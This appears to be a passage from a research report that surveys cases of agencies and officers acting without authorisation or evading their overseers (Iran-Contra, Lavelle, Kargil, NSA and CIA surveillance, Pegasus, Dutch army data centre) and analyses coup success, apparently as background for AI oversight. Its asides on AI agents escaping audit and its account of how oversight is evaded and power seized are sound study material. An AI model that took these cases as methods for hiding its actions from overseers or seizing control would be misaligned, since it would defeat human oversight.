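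The administration was also secretly selling weapons to Iran, against its own stated policy, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Some of the proceeds went to the contras. *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (Walsh, 1993), the final report of Lawrence Walsh's seven-year investigation as independent counsel, describes the arms sales and the support for the contras as two separate operations linked by this diversion of money. Together with foreign and private donations, the arms profits gave the staff an income that Congress had not approved and could not cut. The staff relied on private businessmen and retired officers for much of the work, and destroyed documents and lied to Congress to cover it up.

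Events abroad first exposed the secret. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American survivor, and in November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. Justice Department lawyers then found a memorandum about the diversion in North's files.

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. The majority report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) blamed a "cabal of zealots" within the National Security Council staff. Walsh's Office of Independent Counsel rejected this and attributed the affair to two policies that Reagan had set. Reagan told the investigators that he had not authorised any profit from the arms sales. Lardner and Pincus reported in the *Washington Post* that Walsh found no credible evidence of a crime by Reagan, but concluded that he had "set the stage" for the crimes of others.

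Both accounts can be partly right, because more than one body had a right to decide. Congress had forbidden the aid, so the president's support could not authorise it, although some of his defenders argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council staff. If Reagan's account is true, his own staff also kept the diversion from him.

Juries convicted North on three counts and Poindexter on five, but appeal judges threw out all eight convictions. Congress had granted North immunity so that he would testify, and the judges held that this testimony had tainted his trial. Exposing the operation had therefore made it harder to punish the people involved. Walsh's office charged ten more people and won convictions against seven, according to the National Archives. President George H. W. Bush pardoned two others before their trials.

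### General Lavelle's air strikes

General John Lavelle commanded the US Seventh Air Force in Vietnam from July 1971. At the time the United States had officially stopped bombing North Vietnam, but fighters escorting reconnaissance aircraft could make "protective reaction" strikes. The rules allowed them to hit air defences that fired at American aircraft or were "activated against" them, meaning a radar had locked on.

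Late in 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their radars together, so that a missile crew could wait until the last moment to switch on its own radar and give the pilot almost no warning. Lavelle concluded that American aircraft over the North were now always "activated against". Clodfelter (2026) argues in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* that this was a reasonable reading of the rules. That reading also let Lavelle plan attacks in advance and call them defensive.

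The false reports caused as much trouble as the bombing. After a raid on Dong Hoi airfield on 23 January 1972, a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said that they could not report "no reaction". He later claimed he had meant that they should report a reaction by radar. His director of operations told the wing commander to say that the enemy had fired. The standard form had four boxes for enemy action and none for radar, so the intelligence analysts entered anti-aircraft fire. They did much the same after later raids. The wing also sent Lavelle a second, accurate set of reports.

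Sergeant Lonnie Franks, one of the analysts, wrote to his senator about the false reports. The Air Force's inspector general investigated and counted 28 unauthorised missions, made up of 147 flights. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, removed Lavelle from command and in April 1972 told the public that Lavelle had retired for personal and health reasons. Under pressure from Congress and the press, Ryan admitted in May that the real reason was "irregularities" in Lavelle's command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lavelle retired as a major general, two ranks below his previous rank.

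Recordings from Nixon's White House, released decades later, cast doubt on whether Lavelle had acted without authority. On 3 February 1972 Nixon told Ellsworth Bunker, his ambassador in Saigon, that General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior, could attack missile sites, and added, "Do it, but don't say it." Nixon was about to visit China and did not want to announce more bombing. Melvin Laird, defence secretary at the time, wrote in 2007 that he had told Lavelle to apply the rules "liberally". In 2009 an Air Force board found that Lavelle had enough authority for the raids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010).

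The tapes do not settle whether the earliest disputed raids were authorized, because the first took place in November 1971, three months before Nixon spoke to Bunker. Lavelle's defenders justify these raids by pointing to Laird's encouragement and to the Joint Chiefs, who urged commanders to use the rules more aggressively. But when Lavelle bombed a radar station on 5 January 1972, the Joint Chiefs told Abrams not to let it happen again. The later raids, about 70% of the total by Clodfelter's count, are easier to defend, because accurate summaries of them went up the chain to Nixon and nobody objected. Still, WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012) makes clear that Lavelle did not know about the Oval Office conversations, so he seems to have done what the president wanted without knowing that the president had approved it.

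Nixon's reaction shows why secret approval can be useful to a leader. He privately told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, "I don't want a man persecuted for doing what he thought was right," but publicly said that Lavelle had exceeded his authority and that removing him was proper.

Congress has still not fully restored Lavelle's rank. A Senate committee refused to restore it in 2010. Congress promoted him by one rank in a defence act for 2025, after an inquiry judged his service before Vietnam honourable but would not say the same of his time there. Clodfelter, who wants the full rank restored, objects that neither the senators nor the inquiry examined important documents that remained secret until late 2015.

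### Kargil

Early in 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. At least 1,500 to 2,000 soldiers took more than 300 square miles, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *The Kargil Debate Resurfaces*. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

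The army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, planned the operation with three other generals. According to a review in the Pakistani magazine Herald, they did not tell the air force, the navy or the military's own intelligence agencies. Their cover story was that the fighters were mujahideen, Islamist militants whom the army helped only with supplies. The army paid for the operation from its own resources, so the generals did not need to ask the government for money.

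The first detailed briefing for Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif took place on 17 May, after Indian newspapers had begun to report the fighting. *The making of the Kargil disaster* (Zehra, 2018) describes maps that had military symbols but no text and did not clearly show the Line of Control. Sharif could not tell that the Pakistani positions lay on the Indian side. One general told him he would go down in history as the prime minister who resolved the Kashmir dispute. Afterwards the defence secretary, a retired general, told Sharif that Pakistani troops had crossed the line and that this could mean war.

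The next day Sharif asked Musharraf on whose authority he had done it. "On my own responsibility," Musharraf answered, and offered to withdraw the troops if Sharif ordered it. Sharif decided to support the army instead, so the operation gained civilian approval only after soldiers were in place and India was fighting back.

Musharraf maintained that Sharif had known much earlier. According to the Indian news site Rediff, Sharif replied that one of the briefings in question was about tourism, and the foreign minister, who attended another, also contradicted Musharraf. In Zehra's account, which falls between the two, the generals told Sharif at a meeting in January that they wanted to be more active along the line, but did not tell him the plan. In March he approved a proposal to "upgrade the freedom movement in Kashmir". General Shahid Aziz, who held a senior intelligence post at the time,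 called Kargil a "four-man show" but said that Sharif was not totally in the dark, according to The Siasat Daily's *Kargil, a “4-man show”; Sharif “not” totally in dark*. Most of these witnesses have reputations to protect. Still, SDPI's *Kargil Redux* points out that a government that orders a war is in a very different position from one that learns of it from its generals.

India did the most to expose the operation. Its soldiers discovered the intruders, and its intelligence service intercepted telephone calls between Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff. The Indian government released two of the recordings, partly because, according to Rediff, they suggested that Sharif had not known about the operation. India had an obvious interest in dividing Pakistan's leaders, but Zehra's history also supports the conclusion that Sharif had not known.

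Pakistan eventually withdrew. All four generals later took more senior or influential posts, and Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October. India set up a commission to examine its own failures and published the results, but Pakistan did nothing similar. According to Dawn, Musharraf stopped a small internal study that Shahid Aziz ordered in 2004.

### The "rogue elephant" and plausible denial

Americans had already argued about secret approval in the summer of 1975, when Church suggested that the CIA might have behaved like a rogue elephant. When his committee opened its hearings on the toxin, he said that CIA employees had evidently disobeyed the president. Senator Barry Goldwater replied that much of the criticism of the intelligence services was mistaken or unwarranted. Time reported that Helms called the episode "an aberration" and that Church complained that "ambiguity seems to plague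 the CIA". Church's committee never fully agreed with him about the rogue elephant, and its final report in 1976 concluded that the agency was, broadly speaking, not out of control. A parallel inquiry in the House of Representatives went further and found that the CIA had done what presidents asked of it.

If the agency had mostly obeyed, presidents deserved much of the blame. But the committee could not establish whether a president had ordered several of the worst alleged abuses, including plots to assassinate foreign leaders. At the toxin hearings, Mondale described a pattern in which senior officials denied knowing about an operation, their subordinates said it had been authorized from above, and nobody could produce a document.

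Part of the reason was a doctrine called plausible denial. Colby told the Church Committee that it let the United States deny an operation without anyone being able to prove the denial false. Its purpose was to deceive foreign governments, and Colby said he had rejected it. When Senator Howard Baker questioned him, he conceded that it could also leave the American government ignorant of its own activities.

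Deniability lets leaders have an operation carried out without taking the blame for it. It also protects subordinates who act alone, since they can claim that the leader wanted the operation but could not say so. Without a record of who approved what, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an officer acted with the president's approval and was then abandoned, or never had permission.

### How the cases compare

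| Case | People involved | Money and expertise | Who exposed it | Approximate time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish toxin | Two CIA officers | An existing CIA and army programme | A CIA insider | 5 years |
| Canadian information operation | One command and its units | The command's own staff, with methods from Afghanistan | A newspaper | 3 months |
| Project Coast | A supervising committee, scientists and company managers | Secret military funds and scientists from universities | Fraud investigators, journalists and police | At least 11 years |
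| Iran-Contra | White House staff, other officials and private suppliers; prosecutors charged 14 people | Arms profits and donations; retired officers and businessmen | Nicaraguan soldiers and a Lebanese magazine | 2 years |
| Lavelle's strikes | Commanders, aircrews and analysts | The regular air force | A sergeant | 4 months |
| Kargil | Four planners and at least 1,500 soldiers | The army's own troops and budget | Indian soldiers and journalists | A few months |

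Routine inspection did not uncover any of these operations. The fraud office that investigated Project Coast came closest, but it began more than a decade into the programme, and a drug arrest revealed more about what the programme had done. Insiders exposed the toxin and Lavelle's strikes. Iran-Contra and Kargil came out because they affected people in other countries, who had no reason to keep them secret. An operation aimed at a country's own institutions might not affect anyone abroad.

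Most of the groups already had the resources they needed. Lavelle had aircraft, Musharraf had troops and Gordon had the keys to a storeroom. Only the White House staff had to find new funding, because Congress had cut off the old source. This brought in donors, arms dealers and private aircrews who could expose the operation.

Operations could stay secret even when many people took part. Project Coast involved many more people than the toxin did and stayed secret for longer. Its scientists worked on a "need to know" basis, and some faced threats to their lives if they stepped out of line, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Well over a thousand soldiers took part at Kargil, but an infantryman had no way to know whether the prime minister had approved his orders. Franks was unusual because he could see from his own job that something was wrong, since he had to help write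 the false reports. If software had filled in those reports, one fewer person in the Air Force would have been in a position to complain.

The penalties were light, and these cases alone would give an officer little reason to fear punishment. Lavelle lost his command and two ranks, but the courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter and acquitted Basson, and the generals behind Kargil prospered.

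### Operations that nobody has discovered

These cases show that unauthorized operations are possible, but not how common they are. Historians can study only the operations that became public, which probably differ from those that stayed secret.

The unauthorised operations that the public knows about may overrepresent large ones, because secrets are harder to keep when more people share them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's agencies have carried out 100 unauthorised operations with two participants each and 100 with fifty each, and that every participant has an independent 2% chance of revealing the secret. The chance of exposure is about 4% for a small operation (1 − 0.98²) and about 64% for a large one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so the public would learn of about 4 small operations and 64 large ones. A historian might conclude from these cases that nearly all unauthorised operations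 need many people, although half of them needed only two. Real participants influence one another, but the bias would remain as long as each extra participant made exposure more likely.

Failure also makes exposure more likely. If India had given up the heights at Kargil, as the planners expected, Sharif might have taken the credit and nobody would have asked who gave the order. Operations are easier to discover in open societies, too. Three of these six cases are American, and they are well known partly because Congress held hearings, a prosecutor published a report and archivists released a president's tapes. A lack of known cases in a more secretive country is not evidence that its agencies obey civilian leaders.

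Officials have also destroyed evidence. Knobel agreed to the destruction of documents about Project Coast. Colby testified that the chief of the CIA's Technical Services Division had destroyed a set of records in 1972. Colby later wrote to the Church Committee that, in his testimony, he had been thinking of drugs and chemical agents as well as biological ones. The CIA had no inventory of the destroyed records.

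## Have agencies used surveillance and data tools against or around their overseers?

Officials destroyed records that could have helped inquiries into the CIA's poisons and Project Coast. Digital systems often leave better evidence because they log who searched for what. In some recent cases, investigators could count individual searches and emails. But the agency under investigation usually keeps the logs, and it may be able to use them to watch the people checking its work.

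The cases involve three kinds of tools: those too complex for overseers to understand, those used against overseers, and those that staff adopted without their superiors' approval. None was a frontier model, and most did nothing more advanced than search, copy or compare data.

### The NSA's phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. At first the programme ran on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it could continue only if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, reapproved it about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*.

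The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect phone records in bulk but restricted how it searched them. Before searching the records for a number, the agency needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to a specified terrorist group. But the NSA also used an automated "alert list", developed before the court became involved, to compare each day's incoming records with all the numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. In January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11%, had met the court's standard, according to the court's *Order* (2009).

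But in its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA had written that every foreign number on the list met the standard. An NSA lawyer had sent the draft to colleagues and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, and the government repeated much the same description in every report until December 2008. The NSA later explained that the people who reviewed the draft had understood its terms differently. It also admitted that in 2006 "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

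Judge Reggie Walton accepted only part of this explanation. Some NSA staff had apparently believed that the rule covered only "archived" data. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", because the agency could then avoid the rule by choosing where to store the records. The NSA also said its lawyers had approved the alert list because it resembled the agency's other work. Walton thought that, if so, the NSA had decided to treat these records like any others, rather than misunderstood the wording. His order doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive the court.

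Other violations are easier to attribute to confusion. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without knowing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained the analysts and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version, and two others later searched for 280 unapproved numbers despite the change. In February 2009 the agency discovered that a second automated tool had been making unapproved searches since May 2006.

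As with the Canadian officers, the threat of punishment could not deter analysts who didn't know they were breaking a rule. Inspections also failed to stop the daily violations, which lasted more than two years. Justice Department lawyers had to review a sample of the NSA's reasons for its searches at least twice every sixty days, and the agency's own lawyers carried out spot checks. But a sample of written reasons is unlikely to reveal searches that a program runs without any stated reason.

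The Justice Department reported the alert list to the court on 15 January 2009. The NSA shut the list down nine days later, according to the US government's *Report of the US* (2013), a court filing from August 2009 that was released four years later. Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting records, but analysts now needed the court's approval for each search, except in an emergency that threatened someone's life. He also asked the government to justify the programme, and it could point to only three investigations in nearly three years, all of them preliminary ones opened by the FBI.

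The NSA then had technical, legal and operational experts diagram the whole system and examine each part, and it improved its training. Even so, violations continued to come before the court during 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The public could not read Walton's order until September 2013, when the government released it in a lawsuit brought by civil liberties groups, according to the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013).

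The court imposed its remedy as soon as it had accurate information, but it depended on the NSA for that information. The alert list was a fairly simple program that compared one set of numbers with another. An agency would find it harder to accurately describe to a judge an AI agent that chooses its own searches.

### The CIA and the Senate's files

The NSA's tools affected ordinary callers, and its overseers suffered only from bad information. In January 2014 CIA staff searched the overseers' own files.

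In 2009 the CIA set up a computer network in one of its own buildings for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which was investigating how the agency had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Senate staff could read millions of unredacted documents there and keep their work on separate drives. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, exchanged letters about access with Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), the letters established a common understanding that, within the CIA, only computer administrators could enter the Senate's drives, and only to run the network. But the CIA also monitored the network for security, and a notice at each login warned users to expect no privacy.

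The dispute began over the "Panetta Review", a set of internal summaries that the CIA considered privileged. By early January 2014 a CIA lawyer suspected that Senate staff had them, because the committee had asked for a copy and part of its draft report closely resembled the text. Three computer staff, instructed by two lawyers, used their administrator access to search the Senate's side of the network and found the summaries there. The lawyers also asked a monitoring team to find out whether Senate staff had opened or printed them.

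The lawyers told the monitoring team that the order came from John Brennan, then the CIA's director. The inspector general found no evidence that Brennan had given such an order or knew of the request when the lawyers made it. One of those involved recalled Brennan explicitly telling them to find out. A later CIA review concluded that there had been a misunderstanding because Brennan did not realise what technical methods would be needed to answer his questions.

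On 14 January Brennan ordered everyone to stop, and the next day he told Feinstein what had happened. The CIA's Office of Security nevertheless began its own review, searched Senate staff's emails for keywords and read some of them. In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible computer crime.

That July, the inspector general concluded that the two lawyers and three computer staff had improperly accessed the Senate's drives. He also found that the computer staff had not been candid with investigators and that the crime report against the Senate staff had no factual basis. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, according to PBS. The Justice Department had already declined to prosecute the CIA employees.

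Brennan then appointed a board to decide whether the five deserved punishment, and it cleared them. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) gives the board's reasons. The board found no signed agreement limiting the CIA's access. It also found that CIA staff had often searched the Senate's side for agency documents, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to. It judged the five employees' actions reasonable and thought the evidence did not support the charge that the computer staff had been evasive. However, it agreed that the Office of Security should not have looked at Senate emails. It counted five such emails and considered them trivial.

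The inspector general and the board agreed that the searches took place but disagreed about whether any rule prohibited them. Earlier searches support the board's position less clearly than the board suggests. In 2010 the CIA removed 926 documents from the Senate's side of the network, and a Senate employee objected that the agency had removed the documents and had entered the Senate's files without permission. The White House agreed that the CIA should not remove documents again without telling the Senate. The committee had therefore disputed the CIA's view of its own powers four years earlier.

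The board was also appointed by the director whose own instructions were in question, though its chair, Evan Bayh, was a former senator. Neither inquiry examined the conduct of the Senate staff. One contractor suspected that a faulty search tool had let the staff reach the summaries, while a security team concluded that someone had gone directly to the folder and copied them.

The case came to light because Brennan told Feinstein about it, and she complained. The board recommended that any network shared by two branches of government have a signed agreement on who owns it, who monitors it and how to handle a suspected breach. Such an agreement would remove the ambiguity, but the agency could still see what the people investigating it were reading. Inspectors who used an agency's own AI system to search its files would have the same problem, since the agency might be able to read every question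 they asked.

### Spyware in Mexico

The Mexican government's top human rights official, Under Secretary Alejandro Encinas, was investigating abuses by the armed forces when someone infected his phone with Pegasus spyware. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives an operator remote access to a phone's messages and files, and the phone's owner may not notice. By contrast, when South African generals had General Steyn watched in 1992, he could see the people in the car outside his house.

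The most detailed technical evidence that researchers have published is about people outside the government. *Triple Threat* (2023), by Citizen Lab, a digital research group at the University of Toronto, describes spyware infections on the phone of Jorge Santiago Aguirre, who directed the human rights organisation Centro PRODH. The spyware was active on 22 June and 13 July 2022. On 22 June, a truth commission on the "Dirty War", the Mexican state's earlier campaign against its left-wing opponents, opened its work at a military camp where many of the abuses had taken place.

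Aguirre had already been a target in 2016, and Citizen Lab exposed that attempt in 2017. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador later said the government no longer used Pegasus. But Citizen Lab's *New Pegasus Spyware Abuses Identified in Mexico* (2022) confirmed infections between 2019 and 2021 on the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender. The Mexican digital rights group R3D carried out that investigation with Citizen Lab's help.

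The public evidence about Encinas comes mainly from the press and the president. López Obrador admitted in May 2023 that Encinas had told him about the spying. He said he had told Encinas it did not matter because nobody had meant to spy on anyone, according to The New York Times' *Mexican President Said He Told Ally Not to Worry About Being Spied On* (2023). He also denied that the army was responsible, Blust reported in *'We don’t spy'* (2023). Mexico's national human rights commission said it had found no evidence of state espionage, according to Mexico News Daily.

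Nobody has publicly established who ordered the infections. The army is suspected partly because of its motive and partly because of its reported access to the spyware. According to Ynetnews' *Beyond activists & journalists*, the New York Times reported that only the military in Mexico had access to Pegasus. If so, the army is the most likely operator, though an undisclosed or foreign customer is still possible. Even proof that the army did it would not show whether senior commanders approved or a small unit acted alone. The human rights commission's finding is weak evidence against the army's involvement, because the operator would have a strong reason to hide its records.

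Forensic researchers and journalists did more than official inspectors to expose the infections. Exposure seems to have changed little, since the attacks resumed or continued after the 2017 revelations and after the president's assurance. López Obrador also made punishment unlikely by saying publicly that there was nothing to punish.

### Clearview and the Dutch army

The third group of cases began with staff who wanted to try something new, and the smallest involved individual police officers. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social media and built a face recognition tool to search them. A user uploads a photo of a face, and the tool returns matching photographs with links to where they appeared. Clearview offered officers free trials, so they could start using the tool without getting a purchase approved.

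In February 2020 Toronto's police chief ordered officers to stop using Clearview after learning that some had been using it since the previous October. Sweden's data protection authority investigated after press reports and found that some police employees had used the tool without authorisation. In 2021 it fined the police 2.5 million kronor and ordered more training. The officers were investigating crimes, not trying to escape political control. But budgets are one of the main ways civilians control armed forces and agencies, as when Congress cut off money for the contras, and a free trial lets an agency use software without any funding that could be cut off.

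On 19 March 2020 the Dutch army created the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) to gather and analyse information about the effects of COVID-19. Its commanders also saw a chance to practise "information-driven operations", which they had wanted to do for some time. According to the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC's *Grondslag gezocht*, the report of an independent inquiry led by Harm Brouwer, 151 people worked at the centre at one time or another and produced 87 reports.

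The first reports covered topics such as infections and intensive care beds. The centre soon added arson attacks on 5G masts, pressure on food banks and how well young people were following the rules. From June 2020 it produced separate weekly reports on disinformation, including stories about Bill Gates. It also reported on a planned demonstration against COVID-19 restrictions in The Hague. In August the mailing list reached 94 recipients, including the police and several ministries.

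The inquiry did not find that the army had spied on specific individuals. Most of the personal data passed through a media monitoring tool that gave analysts summaries, and the inquiry found no sign that they had searched for particular people or kept profiles of them. It judged the scale to be limited. But some reports included individuals' political opinions, taken from news stories, and the centre had no legal basis for processing them.

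The army had a legal basis for setting up the centre but not for its activities, which would have been unlawful even if they had involved no personal data. The inquiry concluded that the armed forces had in effect deployed themselves inside the country for eight months, which they may never do in a democracy.

In late February 2020, a Dutch army lawyer advised a senior commander that this kind of data analysis would need a decision by the defence minister. Canadian commanders, by contrast, saw no need to ask for approval that spring. The inquiry found that Dutch managers did not take their lawyers seriously enough and that ministry staff told the minister about the problems too late. Lawyers and privacy advisers also failed to share what they knew with each other. Nobody stopped the work while officials spent months discussing a formal request for military support.

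In November 2020 the newspaper NRC Handelsblad reported that the defence ministry was monitoring the country's own population. The ministry's data protection officer announced an investigation, and later that month the minister stopped the centre from collecting and analysing information. In May 2021 the minister apologised to the people whose statements the centre had collected, and parliament called for an independent inquiry. Defence minister Kajsa Ollongren accepted Brouwer's conclusions in a letter to parliament (Minister van Defensie, 2023). The ministry had by then hired more staff to keep such work within the law, and she promised stronger central direction. She also announced a study of whether soldiers could train in a closed simulation with invented personal data.

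The Dutch government has since proposed a law on military readiness that would give the armed forces a legal basis for processing some personal data. The Raad van State (2026), which advises the government on legislation, accepted the need for the bill but asked for good supervision, a limit on how long data is kept and more rules in the law itself. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Ontwerp Besluit gegevensverwerking Defensie* (2026), published for consultation in July 2026, sets out more detailed rules. Under the bill, parliament would decide what the army may do with people's data, as it should have done before the centre opened. But officers elsewhere might also notice that the army tried the methods before the government proposed a legal basis for them.

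## What has stopped officers who tried to seize power?

The Dutch army's data centre broke the law but left the government in place. Officers who want to remove a government need far more cooperation, because every other armed unit in the country has to help them or at least not resist. About half of all known coup attempts since 1950 have failed, and in some of the best-known failures the plotters were better armed than the people who defeated them.

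### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the most widely used count of coups, which Powell and Thyne still update. They include illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove a country's leader, and they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. From 1950 to 2017, they recorded 475 attempts, of which 235 (49%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* reports a later tally of the same data, with 491 attempts and 245 successes. Attempts fell from 123 in the 1960s to 22 in the 2010s, but Powell and Thyne added one in Niger in August 2026.

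*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its data with five other datasets. The coup success rates range from 40% to 51%, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. The paper, for example, counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, and it excludes mutinies, in which soldiers rise against their officers without trying to take over the government.

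About half of coup attempts succeed, but that rate depends on when plotters choose to move. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they strike as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept, not how strong governments are. That would explain why attempts have become rarer while the share that succeeds has stayed fairly stable, as Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) note in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. The rate also leaves out officers who considered a coup and gave up. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 281 conspiracies alongside 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945, but it cannot include plots that stayed secret.

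### Joining the side that will win

Most of the Ghanaian officers interviewed by the political scientist Naunihal Singh told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup, according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. They wanted to be on the winning side and did not want to waste their soldiers' lives on a lost cause. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups, mostly in Ghana, and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. It rejects two other views of coups. Edward Luttwak's well-known handbook treats them as small battles, which the faster and better-organised side should win, while other writers treat them as a kind of election among officers, who back whichever side they prefer.

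Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what everyone else is doing. Nobody knows in the first few hours who will win, so officers guess what other officers will do. Plotters can win by making their victory look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". If enough commanders believe the plotters are already in control, they stop resisting, which gives the plotters actual control.

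This is why plotters so often go to the television or radio station first. Singh told GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, that these broadcasts are really aimed at the armed forces. A broadcast reaches every commander at the same moment, and each knows that the others have heard it too. A social media post spreads slowly and privately, so an officer who reads it can't tell who else has. Singh also said, in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that generals who show their faces on television are risking their lives, which suggests that they expect to win.

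Baker and his co-authors turn this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. Suppose that an officer who joins a coup gains b if it succeeds and loses k if it fails, and believes that it will succeed with probability P. The officer joins when:

P × b > (1 − P) × k, which is the same as P > k/(b + k)

An officer who would lose three times as much if a coup failed as they would gain if it succeeded will join only if they think its chance of success is above 75%. A convincing broadcast that raises their estimate from 60% to 80% would persuade them to join, even if no one's politics changed and the plotters gained no tanks.

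In the model, even a weak government can survive. In the simplest version, everyone knows almost exactly what share of potential participants would have to join for the government to fall. The coup succeeds only if that share is no larger than b/(b + k), which is 25% with the same numbers. A government that would fall if 30% of potential participants acted together therefore survives, because each doubts that enough others will act. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to predictions of this type.

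Singh found that coups led by more senior officers were more likely to succeed. He divided coups into those from the top, usually led by generals; those from the middle, led by majors and colonels who command the fighting units; and those from the bottom, led by captains, lieutenants or enlisted soldiers. Albrecht and his co-authors found a similar pattern when they compared "elite officers" who already share political power, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, with "combat officers" who do not. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29% (about 83 of 286).

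Singh attributes the difference between ranks to generals' connections and standing, which make a claim of victory believable. Sutton (2016), in a review also called *Seizing Power*, suggests more simply that senior officers command more force. But in Capozza's model, success is highest for "the actors with the least firepower". Generals may also be better at judging when to try. The difference between ranks is large, but it does not show which explanation is right.

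Other critics think Singh leaves out too much. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 excludes important coups in Germany and Japan. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. Some senior generals sympathised with them and others wavered until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the rising. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians can determine whether a coup succeeds. Singh's theory can explain part of this, because once the emperor had spoken, every officer knew which side the others would take. But the emperor's word had that effect because of ideology, and no general could have achieved the same with a broadcast.

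Coups can also fail after plotters seize the television station. In July 2016, Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and made a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. But they had failed to shut down CNN Türk, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on it through an aide's iPhone. Singh blames the plotters' poor execution, while Orbach thinks that no group can now control all the channels in a modern country. An older case is also hard for Singh to explain. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* recalls that plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the message and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway.

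### Algiers, Moscow and Seoul

On the night of 21 April 1961, French paratroopers seized Algiers for four retired generals who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Two of the four, Maurice Challe and Raoul Salan, had commanded all French forces there. As Singh would later recommend, the rebels took the radio station and announced that the army controlled Algeria and the Sahara, although many commanders had not joined them.

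On 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in his general's uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. The radio carried his speech to Algeria, where most of the French soldiers were conscripts. Many of them listened in their barracks on battery-powered transistor radios, which their officers could not easily silence. Conscripts in many units then refused to obey officers who supported the coup. Challe gave himself up on 26 April.

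Each conscript who heard de Gaulle's radio speech knew that the others had heard the same order, so he no longer had to fear being alone in refusing to follow the plotters. Singh credits King Juan Carlos of Spain with defeating a coup in much the same way in 1981, with a televised speech in uniform. But the speech was not the only reason the Algiers coup failed. Several senior commanders had wavered or refused to join before de Gaulle spoke, and the plotters had little support in mainland France.

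In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the chairman of the KGB (the security service) and several colleagues confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters clearly had far more force than their opponents, although The Strategy Bridge's review slightly overstates their support when it says that all the high-level officers backed the coup. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed it.

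Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic, held out in the Russian parliament building while civilians barricaded it. According to Singh, as summarised by Orbach, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in great numbers. This was largely misinformation, but the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack at the last moment. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit, the special forces assigned to lead the assault, later said they had refused to take part. They had good reason to say so once the coup had failed, but they certainly did not storm the building.

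South Korea's crisis in December 2024 was a self-coup. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December, and the army issued a decree banning political activity. Special forces flew to the National Assembly by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Members of the assembly climbed over the fence to reach the chamber. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his climb live, and the public could follow events as they happened, which seems to weaken Singh's doubts about social media. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

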